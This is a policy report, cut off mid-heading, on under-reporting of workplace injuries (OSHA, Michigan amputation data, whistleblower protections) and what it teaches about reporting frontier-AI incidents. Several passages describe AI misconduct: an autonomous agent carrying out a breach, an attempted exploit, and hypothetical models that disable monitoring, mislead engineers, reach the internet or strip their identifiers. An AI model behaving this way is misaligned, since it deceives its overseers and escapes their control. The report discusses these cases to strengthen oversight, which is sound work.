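Since January 2015, OSHA has required employers to report every amputation, loss of an eye and in-patient hospital admission within 24 hours. Before then, they had to report hospital admissions only when an accident hospitalised at least three workers. Employers reported 10,388 severe injuries in the first year. Michaels (2016), then head of OSHA, estimated in *Year One of OSHA's Severe Injury Reporting Program* that "perhaps 50% or more" of severe injuries went unreported. The estimate drew partly on the number of claims in state workers' compensation programmes, but Michaels published no calculation.

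The Labor Department's inspector general repeated Michaels's figure two years later in *OSHA Needs to Improve the Guidance for Its Fatality and Severe Injury* (Department of Labor OIG, 2018), so this is not a second measurement. The auditors also cite a separate study from Massachusetts, where health officials used compensation claims to identify 120 of the most serious amputations. Employers had reported only 38 of these to OSHA, or 32 percent. Two states that run their own safety programmes also used claims to estimate the share of severe injuries that employers failed to report. One estimated less than a quarter, and the other about half.

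OSHA was also lenient with employers that reported late. The auditors sampled 21 cases reported between 2 and 47 days after the event and found that OSHA should have penalized the employer in 17 of them but had not.

The Department of Labor's inspector general recommended that OSHA train its staff to detect unreported injuries. OSHA replied that it was unclear what more it could do unless the law allowed agencies to share information or OSHA received much more money for the search. OSHA had a point, because training can't give an inspector access to hospital records. But some OSHA offices were already checking with medical examiners and ambulance crews, and others could have done the same. Of the audit's four recommendations, the inspector general lists only the one on training as still open.

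Michaels describes a case in which an outside report led OSHA to hazards that an employer tried to hide. A staffing agency told OSHA that a worker had lost a finger at a client's factory. When inspectors arrived, the manufacturer closed the doors to a production line, parked forklifts in front of them, turned off the lights and told the workers to be quiet. The inspectors still found the room, which contained a row of machines that could have cut off more fingers.

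### Employers that filed nothing

Many employers must also send OSHA a yearly summary of their injury totals. A missing summary should be easier to spot than a missing injury, since OSHA needs only a list of the workplaces that must file. In 2021, GAO compared the filings with Census Bureau data and estimated that employers had filed for 35 percent of the workplaces covered in 2016, 42 percent in 2017 and 46 percent in 2018. The Census data don't match the legal criteria exactly, so these figures can't prove that any particular employer broke the rule.

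OSHA compared the filings with a commercial business directory and found nearly 220,000 employers that appeared not to have filed for 2019. It sent reminder postcards to about 27,000 of them and said it could not afford to write to the rest. From December 2017 to September 2019, it cited 255 employers for failing to file.

Employers with many injuries have a reason not to file, because OSHA uses the summaries to choose workplaces for inspection. To counter this, OSHA added suspected non-filers to its inspection list for fiscal year 2019, but only 750 of almost 239,000, or about 1 in 320. OSHA also didn't know how well the postcards worked. It could have found out cheaply by choosing the recipients at random and comparing their later filing rate with everyone else's.

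An AI regulator would have a far shorter list to check. One official with a list of California's large frontier developers could notice if any failed to send the required summary of its internal risk assessments. The state could also ask each developer to declare on the same form whether it had any reportable incidents. At present, a developer that conceals an incident looks the same as one that had none. If developers had to sign a declaration of "none", later evidence could prove it false.

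### How Michigan finds unreported amputations

Michigan has combined hospital records with compensation claims since 2006. Hosner and Harduar Morano (2026), in *Work-Related Amputations in Michigan*, describe the current process:

1. The state's 134 acute care hospitals must send a university team the records of patients with an amputation diagnosis.
2. The team reads each record to see whether the injury happened at work, and tries to phone the patient if the record is unclear.
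3. It matches the records to compensation claims, first by Social Security number and date of injury, then by looser combinations such as surname and date of birth. Someone checks the matches by hand after each round.
4. The state's safety agency reviews cases from the hospital records in which an inspector would probably find the cause, such as a saw without a guard.
5. The agency decides which of these workplaces to inspect.

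The system counts at least roughly twice as many amputations as the Bureau estimates from employers' answers. The figures below come from Largo and Rosenman, Hosner and Harduar Morano, and a Michigan State University report on 2018 to 2020.

| Period | Michigan's count | Bureau's estimate | Share missing from the Bureau's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | 4,140 | 1,770 | 57% |
| 2018–2020 | 1,321 | 690 | 48% |
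| 2021–2022 | 767 | 300 | 61% |

Employers are not responsible for the whole gap, because the Bureau's estimate covers only amputations that led to time away from work or altered hours, and it excludes the self-employed and workers on small farms. Largo and Rosenman identified 330 self-employed people and farm workers in their count. Without them, the gap for 2006 to 2012 would still be 54 percent, but nobody knows how many of the remaining workers took no time off.

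The same injury can also appear under different categories in different records. Of the 241 amputations found in both the hospital records and the claims for 2021 and 2022, the claims listed 124 as some other kind of injury. An official who searched the claims only for amputations would have missed about half of the 241.

The 24-hour rule allows a fairer test because it covers amputations whether or not the worker took time off. Reilly, Wang and Rosenman, in *Evaluation of the characteristics of injured workers and employer compliance*, compared employers' reports with hospital records for 2016 to 2018, excluding workers the rule did not cover. They found 1,366 amputations. Employers had reported 575 of them, or 42 percent. Using capture-recapture, they estimated that another 465 amputations appeared in neither source, which would lower the reported share to 31 percent.

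Employers with 250 or more workers reported 68 percent of their amputations, and those with ten or fewer reported 18 percent. This gap fits Michaels's suspicion that many small employers did not know about the rule. Unionised employers reported 93 percent, but that figure is probably too high because the researchers took union status from inspection records, and many inspections start with an employer's own report.

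The same team, Reilly, Wang and Rosenman, found similar results for hospital admissions in *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization*. Of the 2,887 admissions they counted over the same three years, employers had reported 44 percent.

| Share that employers reported | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amputations | 39.6% | 44.9% | 41.9% |
| Hospital admissions | 42.0% | 43.6% | 45.0% |

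Neither series shows a statistically significant rise. Kica and Reilly found that employers reported only 18 percent of amputations and 28 percent of admissions in the first year of Michigan's rule, though reporting improved somewhat in the second half of that year. If the studies counted cases in the same way, reporting improved quickly as employers learned of the rule, then stalled with less than half of cases reported.

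The hospital records were incomplete too, missing 213 of the 575 amputations and just over half of the admissions that employers reported. One reason may be that the team found most admissions by looking for patients whose expected payer was workers' compensation. A regulator therefore can't treat a missing outside record as proof that nothing happened.

### What the referrals led to

From 2006 to 2012, Michigan's safety agency carried out about 170 inspections after referrals from the amputation system. Inspectors found 1,566 violations and imposed $652,755 in penalties. They cited 93 percent of the companies they visited, mostly for missing machine guards or other dangers directly related to the injury.

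In 2021 and 2022, the agency inspected 37 of the 426 workplaces the team had identified from hospital records. It cited 30 of them for a hazard directly related to the amputation. None had fixed the hazard, even after three to six months. At one meat plant, a worker lost a thumb in a mixer that had no cover. The company paid $2,500 in penalties for the missing cover and for failing to report the amputation.

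The agency chose workplaces where it expected to find a hazard, so these results don't describe employers in general. They do show that hospital records can lead inspectors to machines that are still dangerous. The inspections look like a weak deterrent to underreporting. Fewer than 9 percent of the identified workplaces were inspected, and the average penalty was about $5,300. Averaged over all 426 workplaces, penalties came to less than $500 each, and much of that was for the hazard rather than for failing to report.

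Reilly and colleagues measured compliance across the state, but nobody has measured whether the inspected employers reported later injuries more reliably. Michigan could use its own records to compare later reporting by inspected employers with that of similar employers it did not inspect. The number of amputations fell by 46 percent between 2006 and 2022, but without such a comparison nobody can tell how much the inspections contributed.

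### Costs and limits

Largo and Rosenman call the system "fairly simple to maintain" but do not give its cost. Staff had to sort through 11,966 hospital records from seven years to find about 3,600 work-related amputations. Reilly and colleagues wrote to 184 patients whose records did not name the employer or left the cause unclear, and only 19 replied. On a CDC page, the Michigan researchers suggest also requiring employers to name the hospital in their reports, which would make matching easier.

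Confidentiality prevents some referrals. Michigan's compensation agency shares its claims for research and monitoring, but not for enforcement. In 2021 and 2022, 154 of the 767 amputations appeared only in the claims, so the safety agency could not review them. Letting the safety agency use the claims might catch more employers, but it could also make the agencies and companies that hold such records less willing to share them.

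The checks are also slow. Hospitals send their records only every three months, so an inspector working from them could easily miss federal OSHA's six-month deadline for issuing a citation.

The Bureau has tried to use several sources to count injuries on a larger scale. Congress funded research that began in 2010 and included a count of amputations and carpal tunnel cases. Wiatrowski (2013), in *BLS Research Into Completeness of Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, reported that the method was impractical nationally because matching was technically difficult, it took too many resources, and states had different data. This is a good objection to a national count, which needs comparable records from every state. It matters less for enforcement, because Michigan can inspect its own sawmills regardless of which records Ohio keeps.

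### Outside traces of an AI incident

For AI, nobody fills the hospitals' role of sending one office a record of every suspected incident. But many incidents leave evidence with someone other than the developer. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* envisages reports from users, victims and others with knowledge of an incident, as well as from companies. The table lists the main places a regulator could look.

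| Who holds the trace | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The affected company | Logins, network addresses and altered files | The company may not notice, or may blame a human hacker |
| Cloud and payment companies | Which account rented a server or bought something, and when | The account may be stolen, and privacy law may limit access |
| Government evaluators | What a model did in the tests they ran | They see only some models, and only in those tests |
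| Users | Harmful answers, unwanted messages or purchases | They can't see what the model did out of their sight |
| News databases | Events that journalists have covered | They miss most minor events and can be months late |

The company affected by an AI incident can be the best source of information about it. Hugging Face detected the July 2026 breach itself and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack. OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). GovAI argues that the public's reliance on outsiders such as Hugging Face, and on developers' own disclosures, points to important gaps in the existing reporting rules.

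News databases take little work to check but are too slow for a 15-day deadline. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) report an average reporting delay of 170 days in their data for automated vehicles, where California's mandatory crash reports allow a comparison. They also warn that the AI Incident Database includes too few minor events and too many high-profile ones. A regulator could still look up each covered developer in the database once a year and ask about any event the developer had not reported.

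Outside records rarely explain what went wrong. An inspector can use a hospital record to decide which factory to visit, but still has to examine the saw to learn how the injury happened. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that public accounts of AI incidents usually lack the agent's activity logs and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. They recommend that developers keep this information and give it to investigators on request.

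A regulator could combine the two kinds of evidence by collecting reports of suspicious activity from breached companies and cloud providers. It would then send the times and network addresses in those reports to every frontier developer, and require each one to search its logs and answer in writing. The search might turn up incidents a developer had overlooked, and a developer hiding an incident would have to admit it or lie to an official. There are few enough frontier developers for a regulator to question them all, which OSHA could never do with every American employer.

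The law should settle in advance who may use these records for enforcement. Government evaluators, for example, may depend on developers for early access to models, and some developers might stop cooperating if the evaluators' findings went straight to an enforcement agency. But a complete ban on sharing the findings with the agency would put it in the same position as Michigan's inspectors with the compensation claims.

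### Incidents with no outside trace

For some AI incidents, only the developer has any record. For example, a model under test might try to reach the internet before a firewall blocks it, or a model that helps write the developer's software might switch off a monitoring program and then mislead the engineer who asks about it.

This is a serious gap for California's law, because outsiders will seldom see a model deceive its own developer, the one kind of critical safety incident that doesn't require harm. A regulator therefore can't use outsiders' records to check whether developers report this deception or most near misses. To find these incidents, a regulator has to rely on audits of the developer's logs and on the people who work there.

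Other incidents do leave a trace outside the company, but nobody recognises it as the result of an AI incident. An agent that reads public web pages without permission may look like an ordinary visitor, and a false tip from a model may look like any other false tip. With open-weight models, even the developer may have no record to match against a victim's logs.

### Making agents identifiable

GovAI recommends that the law require more reliable ways to trace an agent back to whoever is responsible for it. For example, each agent could send an identifier with every request it makes to an outside system. The identifier could contain the developer's name, a run number and a digital signature (a code that others can check but can't easily forge). The outside system's log would then include the name of the responsible company, which was missing from some of Michigan's hospital records. A website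 owner who found an unwanted change could report the run number, and the developer could look up the transcript.

An agent that breaks out of its limits might remove its identifier or act through a hijacked computer. The developer should add the identifier at a network gateway that the agent can't control. The developer could also give the regulator a list of the network addresses its test systems use, so officials could recognise some traffic that lacks an identifier. The list should include contractors' systems, such as the one from which Anthropic's models reached the internet.

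Criminals who run open-weight models would leave identifiers out, so a missing identifier would not prove that a human was responsible. To protect privacy, the run number should reveal nothing to the website, and only the developer should be able to connect it to a user.

Identifiers would probably help most when outsiders notice something odd and the developer disputes it. OpenAI, for example, said it could not confirm the attempted exploit at RubyGems. If the registry's logs had included signed run numbers, OpenAI could have checked the transcripts of those runs, and an investigator could have asked to see them.

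## Protecting and rewarding employees who report

When an AI incident leaves no trace outside the company, a regulator may learn of it only if an employee reports it. Reporting is risky because the employee depends on the company for a salary and often owns shares in it. Governments can make reporting easier in four main ways. They can ban employers from punishing people who report, pay people for useful information, set up a neutral body that takes reports in confidence, or give worker representatives the power to raise problems.

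Some studies of these designs count reports, some test whether records became more accurate, and some look for a fall in injuries or fraud. A rise in reports can give a regulator useful leads even if the company's own records stay as incomplete as before.

### Bans on retaliation

Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 forbids employers to fire or otherwise punish workers for reporting an injury, raising a safety concern or taking part in an OSHA investigation. A worker has only 30 days after being punished to complain to OSHA, whereas OSHA has six months to cite an employer for a missing log entry. If OSHA finds that the employer broke the law, the Labor Department can sue for reinstatement and lost pay. If the department doesn't sue, the worker can't sue under section 11(c).

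Employers face no fines for breaking section 11(c), according to *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022). The section itself mentions none, though Mondaq's guide for employers, *OSHA Retaliation Claims Under Section 11(c)*, lists them among the possible penalties. Without fines, an employer that loses may pay little more than the wages it would have owed anyway. Workers also face a high burden of proof. In a 1990 government report, fewer than 10 percent of OSHA inspectors said that workers could definitely complain without fear of retaliation. That survey is old, but section 11(c)'s deadline and remedies date from 1970.

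American employers can normally dismiss a worker for any reason, but from the 1970s, courts in many states let workers sue if an employer fired them for claiming workers' compensation or for whistleblowing. Workers who won could collect punitive damages as well as lost pay. One state had this "public policy exception" in 1970, 15 had it by 1980 and 42 by 1990.

Johnson and colleagues used the different adoption dates to compare injury rates in states with and without the exception. Injuries and illnesses fell by 11 to 13 percent after a state adopted it, starting the following year. State statutes against retaliation had less consistent effects, and reduced injuries more where penalties were larger. On this evidence, a ban as weak as section 11(c) probably achieves little.

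The study measured harm rather than reporting. If the exception also made workers more willing to report injuries, the number recorded should have risen, so better reporting can't explain the fall. Employers also complied better with safety rules afterwards, which suggests they made real improvements once workers could complain safely.

### Lowering the cost of speaking up

A worker who wins a retaliation case may still have spent months without pay. Unemployment benefits reduce the cost of losing a job, whatever the reason for the dismissal. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) tested whether large increases in these benefits make employees more willing to report. After the increases, employees filed more safety complaints with the regulator, and violations and penalties also rose. The rise in violations suggests that the extra complaints were not groundless. The effects were concentrated in firms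 where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos did not test whether employers' injury logs became more complete.

Cutting unemployment benefits appears to discourage reporting. In *The Value of Outside Options Amid the Threat of Retaliation*, Dahl and Knepper (2022) studied sexual harassment complaints to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. They could not observe unreported harassment, so they looked at the share of complaints that the commission judged to have merit. When losing a job would hurt people more financially, those with weaker evidence may stay silent, which should raise that share. An earlier version of the paper found that the share rose by more than 30 percent after North Carolina halved its unemployment programme. This is indirect evidence of silence, because worse harassment could also produce stronger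 complaints.

An AI regulator could track the same measure, the share of employee tips that prove correct. If that share rose from 40 to 80 percent while the number of tips fell, employees might be reporting only when they had overwhelming proof.

People also stay silent because they don't expect a regulator to act. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, examined 554 OSHA press releases about employers that had broken safety rules. OSHA issued a press release only if the penalty exceeded a threshold, so the researchers could compare counties where a violation was publicised with counties in the same state where the penalty was below the threshold. Tips about the same industry rose by about 15 percent in the counties with a press release. The rise came mostly after press releases that mentioned OSHA's whistleblower programme, and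 it faded after about six months.

OSHA then carried out about 14 percent more inspections in response to tips and found 21 percent more violations. Heese and Leonelli also estimate that the press releases prevented 144 injuries, but this figure is doubtful. In their printed calculation, they multiply a fall of 0.48 percent by 18 months, 0.03 injuries a month and 554 press releases, which gives one or two injuries. The fall would have to be 48 percent to reach 144, which is implausibly large when each press release produced less than one extra tip on average.

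An AI regulator could copy the press releases cheaply by publishing cases that began with an employee's tip. It would have to leave out the tip if mentioning it could let the company identify the employee.

### Cash rewards

The False Claims Act, an American law from 1863, lets private citizens sue companies that defraud the government. The person who sues receives part of any money recovered, usually 15 to 30 percent. A reward can compensate an employee for a damaged career, which a ban on retaliation often fails to do.

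Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos studied more than 5,000 of these lawsuits in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (2021). Three appeals court rulings had increased the possible rewards in only some parts of the country. Courts covered by the rulings received 6.9 percent more lawsuits than otherwise expected.

Critics argue that rewards attract weak or opportunistic claims and encourage employees to bypass their own company. Mondaq's *New Whistleblower Rules Encourage a Nation of Paid Informants* raises the question of whether rewards distort what people report. An earlier paper by Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) partly supports the critics. Only 30 percent of the lawsuits it studied ended in a settlement, and whistleblowers had first reported the problem inside the company in only half.

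For setting the size of a reward, however, the quality of the additional claims matters more than the average quality of all claims. In the 2021 study, the Justice Department joined a slightly larger share of lawsuits after the rulings, and a slightly larger share ended in settlement. Many weak additional claims should have lowered both shares. Employees also reported internally first as often as before. The objection therefore fails for this programme. But a whistleblower under the False Claims Act has to file a lawsuit, and a scheme that paid for tips sent through a web form might attract more weak claims.

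The same study followed up to 1,168 whistleblowers. In 79 percent of cases, they said the employer had retaliated, and more than a third said they had been fired. These figures probably overstate the usual risk, because someone whose employer listened has less reason to sue. The whistleblowers' income fell by up to 8.6 percent, or about $6,500 a year, compared with similar colleagues. This estimate is rough because the researchers inferred income from the neighbourhoods where people lived. The expected reward of about $140,000 would cover that loss for roughly 21 years.

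Rewards may also deter wrongdoing, because managers know any employee could profit by revealing it. Since 2011 the SEC has paid whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. The accounting researchers Berger and Lee compared companies first exposed to whistleblower rewards by this programme with companies already exposed to them under similar state laws. They estimated that the probability of accounting fraud fell by 12 to 22 percent at the newly exposed companies. *The deterrent effect of the SEC Whistleblower Program* (Wiedman and Zhu, 2023) also found less fraud in financial reporting after the programme began.

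This is useful evidence for incident reporting because financial accounts, like incident registers, are records that companies keep about themselves. But Berger and Lee measured fraud only indirectly, using the F-score, a statistical estimate of how likely a company is to have manipulated its accounts. A lower score could mean that companies manipulated their accounts less, or that they hid the manipulation better.

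### Confidential reports in aviation, railways and hospitals

Rewards for reporting and bans on retaliation are mainly meant for people who report someone else's wrongdoing. A pilot who misheard an instruction and nearly landed on the wrong runway has a different problem, because the pilot would be reporting their own mistake.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is designed for such reports. NASA has run it since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts can phone them for details, and remove names before adding a report to the public database. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

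*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* explains why a regulator would hand reports to another body. A system meant for learning needs people to admit mistakes, but one meant for accountability has to punish some of those people, so few systems do both well. The FAA also runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of staff. A study cited in the paper estimated that 91 percent of collisions with wildlife reached the FAA's reporting systems. Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports in the database and added details to another 7 percent. However, these collisions are usually nobody's fault, so staff may be much less willing to report their own errors.

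The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) can't measure how often errors happen, because nobody knows what share of them people report. It is better at revealing new kinds of problems, such as a confusing runway sign that several pilots misread. A similar system for AI could collect reports of test environments that turned out to have an open internet connection.

American railways have a similar programme, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), but few have joined. A railway that takes part agrees, within set limits, not to discipline workers for the near misses they report. NASA removes the names, and a team from the union, management and the railway regulator looks for causes. The seven large freight railways mostly stayed out until a train carrying dangerous chemicals derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023. All seven then promised to join, but wanted to keep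 the right to discipline some of the workers who reported.

Voluntary membership is a weakness because the workers who most need protection may have employers that refuse to join. The problem would be worse in AI, where one refusal could exclude a large share of the people who work on frontier models. A law could avoid this by requiring every frontier developer to take part while letting each employee decide whether to report. Safe harbours for companies would not be enough to protect employees, since a company that faces no penalty can still dismiss the engineer who made the mistake.

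In hospitals, even a widely available reporting channel can miss most events. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) identified cases in which hospital care had harmed Medicare patients and found only 14 percent of them in the hospitals' incident reporting systems, according to its 2012 report, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*. Hospital administrators said that staff had not seen another 61 percent as reportable. The remaining 25 percent were events that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. Administrators may not know, or may not want to say, how often staff were afraid to report, but confusion about what to report was clearly a large part of the problem.

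A newer review, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, similarly found that many hospitals used narrow definitions of harm and investigated few of the events they captured. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that, of 266 events at 154 hospitals, the hospitals missed 49 percent, and the inspector general could not tell whether they had captured another 16 percent. Hospitals had clearly captured the remaining 35 percent or so. The increase from 14 percent in the earlier review doesn't prove that staff were reporting more, because the newer review also counted events that hospitals found through other monitoring systems.

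Hospitals also reported only five of the 15 captured events that they had to report to federal or state authorities, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. If hospitals capture reportable events at the same 35 percent rate as other harm, only about 12 percent of reportable events reach the authorities (0.35 × 5/15). This estimate is very rough because it rests on only 15 cases.

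AI developers could have the same problem. An engineer who sees an agent use a stray password may see it as a clever shortcut or an ordinary bug. Staff need concrete examples of what to report, preferably the same observable events that the law lists. They also need someone to tell them what happened after they made a report.

### Worker representatives in coal mines

A union can file a complaint on behalf of its members, which can keep the employer from learning who first noticed the problem. In mines organised by the United Mine Workers of America, safety committees do their own inspections and accompany government inspectors. Under one of the union's main contracts, they can also shut down a dangerous section of a mine.

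Researchers had long found that unionised mines reported as many injuries as other mines, or more. Either unions did not make mines safer, or their members reported a larger share of their injuries. Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, tried to determine which explanation was right, using data on 2,645 American underground mines from 1993 to 2010. She compared injuries that are hard to hide, such as deaths and fractures, with ones that are easy to hide, such as strained backs.

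Compared with similar non-union mines, unionised mines had at least 20 percent fewer traumatic injuries, such as fractures, burns and cuts, and less than half as many deaths. But they reported over 25 percent more non-traumatic injuries, such as strains. Unions are unlikely to prevent fractures while causing strains, so union miners probably reported a larger share of their strains.

The article's raw counts allow a rough estimate of how many injuries may be missing. Unionised mines reported 2.3 non-traumatic injuries for every traumatic one, and other mines reported 1.4. If the true ratio was 2.3 everywhere, non-union mines had about 47,000 non-traumatic injuries and did not report about 19,000 of them, or 40 percent. RSSB used similar reasoning to estimate Network Rail's missing injuries.

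That estimate does not adjust for mine size or extraction method. Morantz adjusted her main results for such differences, but she had no data on the miners themselves. If union miners were older, they might really have had more strained backs. Some may also have exaggerated their injuries. Neither possibility explains why unionised mines had fewer deaths.

Unions may also make other protections work better, because representatives can help employees understand and use their legal rights. Johnson and colleagues found that bans on retaliatory firing reduced injuries more at unionised employers, and Heese and Leonelli found that press releases increased tips mainly in highly unionised states.

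The table compares the evidence on each design. It leaves out ASRS, C3RS and the hospital systems because the figures above don't compare similar workplaces with and without a confidential channel.

| Change | More reports? | Truer records? | Less harm or wrongdoing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State courts ban retaliatory firing | Not measured | Not measured | Yes, 11–13% fewer injuries |
| Higher unemployment benefits | Yes | Not measured | Not measured, but officials found more violations |
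| OSHA press releases | Yes, about 15% more tips | Not measured | Possibly, but the size is doubtful |
| Larger rewards under the False Claims Act | Yes, 6.9% more lawsuits | Not measured | Not measured |
| SEC rewards | Not measured | Probably, judging by an accounting score | Yes, by the same score |
| Unions in coal mines | Yes, for injuries that are easy to hide | Probably | Yes, fewer traumatic injuries and deaths |

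### Protections for AI staff

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that his refusal put nearly $2 million of vested shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter against broad confidentiality agreements. They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but that many of the dangers they worried about were legal.

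The Hugging Face breach fell below California's reporting threshold, so an employee who revealed it might not have been reporting a violation of SB 53.

SB 53 partly fills this gap. It protects staff who report concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. They must reasonably believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, but the company need not have broken any law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell anyone who uses it how the company is responding.

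But this protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer who maintains the computing cluster may notice an unexplained internet connection but be unprotected because they have no formal responsibility for risk. Staff at the contractor that built Anthropic's test environment could also be unprotected.

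Another California law protects employees who report a violation of the law, so "illusion" is too strong. But that law doesn't protect someone who reports a danger that is lawful. SB 53's high threshold also makes reporting harder, because an employee who sees a near miss has to judge whether it involves a catastrophic risk. The legislature should extend SB 53's protection to everyone who works on a frontier model, including contractors, and make it cover the observable events that developers ought to report.

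In the EU, staff can report suspected breaches of the AI Act directly to the AI Office, which opened an online channel in November 2025 and accepts anonymous reports. The EU's whistleblower directive bans retaliation, but Dey and colleagues note that it does not require member states to offer rewards. Unclear definitions also make the channel less useful, because an employee will struggle to know whether an incident is a breach if lawyers can't agree whether the Act covers it.

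The United States still has no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) has sponsors from both parties and went to a Senate committee in May 2025. It was still there in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, and in August Sayidali and colleagues were urging Congress to strengthen the proposals. The bill would protect people who report AI security vulnerabilities as well as violations. Employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports support from 22 groups and says severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage reporting.

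A second proposal could cover AI companies. In October 2026, three members of the House introduced a bill to protect people who report wrongdoing at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). The bill applies to former workplaces as well as current ones, which matters because people in the AI industry often change employers.

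Double back pay may not be enough for someone whose main asset is company shares. Suppose an engineer earns $300,000 a year, spends a year out of work and loses $2 million in shares. Double back pay would bring $600,000, leaving the engineer $1.7 million worse off unless the court also compensated for the shares. AI whistleblower laws should therefore protect shares explicitly and ban agreements that make former employees give them up for speaking to a regulator.

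Rewards based on existing AI fines would not close the gap either. At the SEC's rates of 10 to 30 percent, the reward from California's maximum fine of $1 million would be $100,000 to $300,000. An employee who reported a near miss that broke no law would get nothing, because there would be no fine. A percentage reward could also tempt someone to wait until a small problem became a large violation. A fixed payment for a prompt, accurate report would avoid that temptation and could cover near misses, but the regulator would need to refuse payment to anyone who deliberately caused the incident.

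Without waiting for legislation, companies can remove non-disparagement clauses, pay for independent legal advice and state in employment contracts that staff may go to a regulator first. An internal reporting channel alone deserves less trust. In the False Claims Act lawsuits, whistleblowers said that companies had usually ignored the problem and had opened an internal investigation in only 6 percent of cases. People whose companies fixed the problem would rarely have sued, so companies probably investigate more often than that. Even so, a developer could regularly tell the regulator how many internal reports it received and what it did about each one.

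### When only six people know

Anonymity protects a warehouse worker who reports a blocked fire exit, because hundreds of colleagues could have seen it. It gives less protection to an employee who reports an AI incident during a test, because only six people may know about it. If two of them were on holiday and a third had defended the test in a meeting, the company could narrow the source down to the other three.

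Many workers doubt that anonymity will protect them. Heese and Leonelli cite a survey in which 59 percent of respondents thought their identity would come out even if they reported anonymously. *Whistle-blowers face retaliation* describes a survey of 490 internal auditors who had reported misconduct. Those who reported anonymously and were later identified appeared more likely to suffer retaliation than those who had been open from the start. Only about 8 percent of the auditors, or roughly 40 people, reported any retaliation, so the comparison is based on few cases.

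A regulator can expose an employee who reported a test by requesting that test's logs. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an employee has told the regulator about a particular test. The regulator requests the logs of every test it is told about and a random 5 percent of the others. If it requests the logs of this test, the developer should raise its estimate to 83 percent (0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05)). If the regulator routinely requested half of the other logs, the estimate would rise only to 33 percent. If it routinely received every log, the estimate would stay at 20 percent.

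Random requests therefore give an employee little cover unless the regulator makes a great many of them. Standing access to all preserved logs would be better, because auditors could then follow up a tip without asking the company for anything. The neutral body that received the tip could pass on only a run number and date, since colleagues might recognise a phrase in the employee's account.

Regular questionnaires could also protect employees who report. Every three months, the neutral body could ask everyone who worked on model tests, including contractors, whether they had seen any event on a standard list. Because everyone would have to reply, contact with the body would not identify anyone as a reporter. Like private interviews during an audit, the questionnaires would also reach people who had noticed something but would never have filed a complaint.

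None of these methods will always work, so the law also has to protect employees whom the company can identify. But it is hard to prove why a company acted against an employee. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male employee. She denies this, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

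SB 53 makes retaliation cases somewhat easier for the employees it covers. Once an employee shows that a report contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Other AI laws should copy this rule and give employees far longer than section 11(c)'s 30 days to complain, since a company can wait until the next performance review to retaliate.

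Elected safety representatives could also help. If a representative could read the incident register and the list of dismissed alerts, a colleague would only have to suggest which week to look at. The representative could then raise the event with the regulator as their own discovery. The evidence from coal mines comes from representatives covered by a union contract. An AI developer's representatives would need similar job security, because if the company could dismiss them at will, they would face the same risk as the colleagues they were trying to protect.

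## Crash reporting for automated vehicles: a mandatory AI reporting rule in practice

The reporting laws for frontier AI are too new to show how companies behave under them, but makers of automated cars have had to report crashes to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), since 2021. NHTSA served its reporting order on 108 companies on 29 June that year, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order set up one of the oldest mandatory reporting schemes for AI systems, and the scheme has already had many of the same problems as workplace injury logs.

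### Which crashes companies must report

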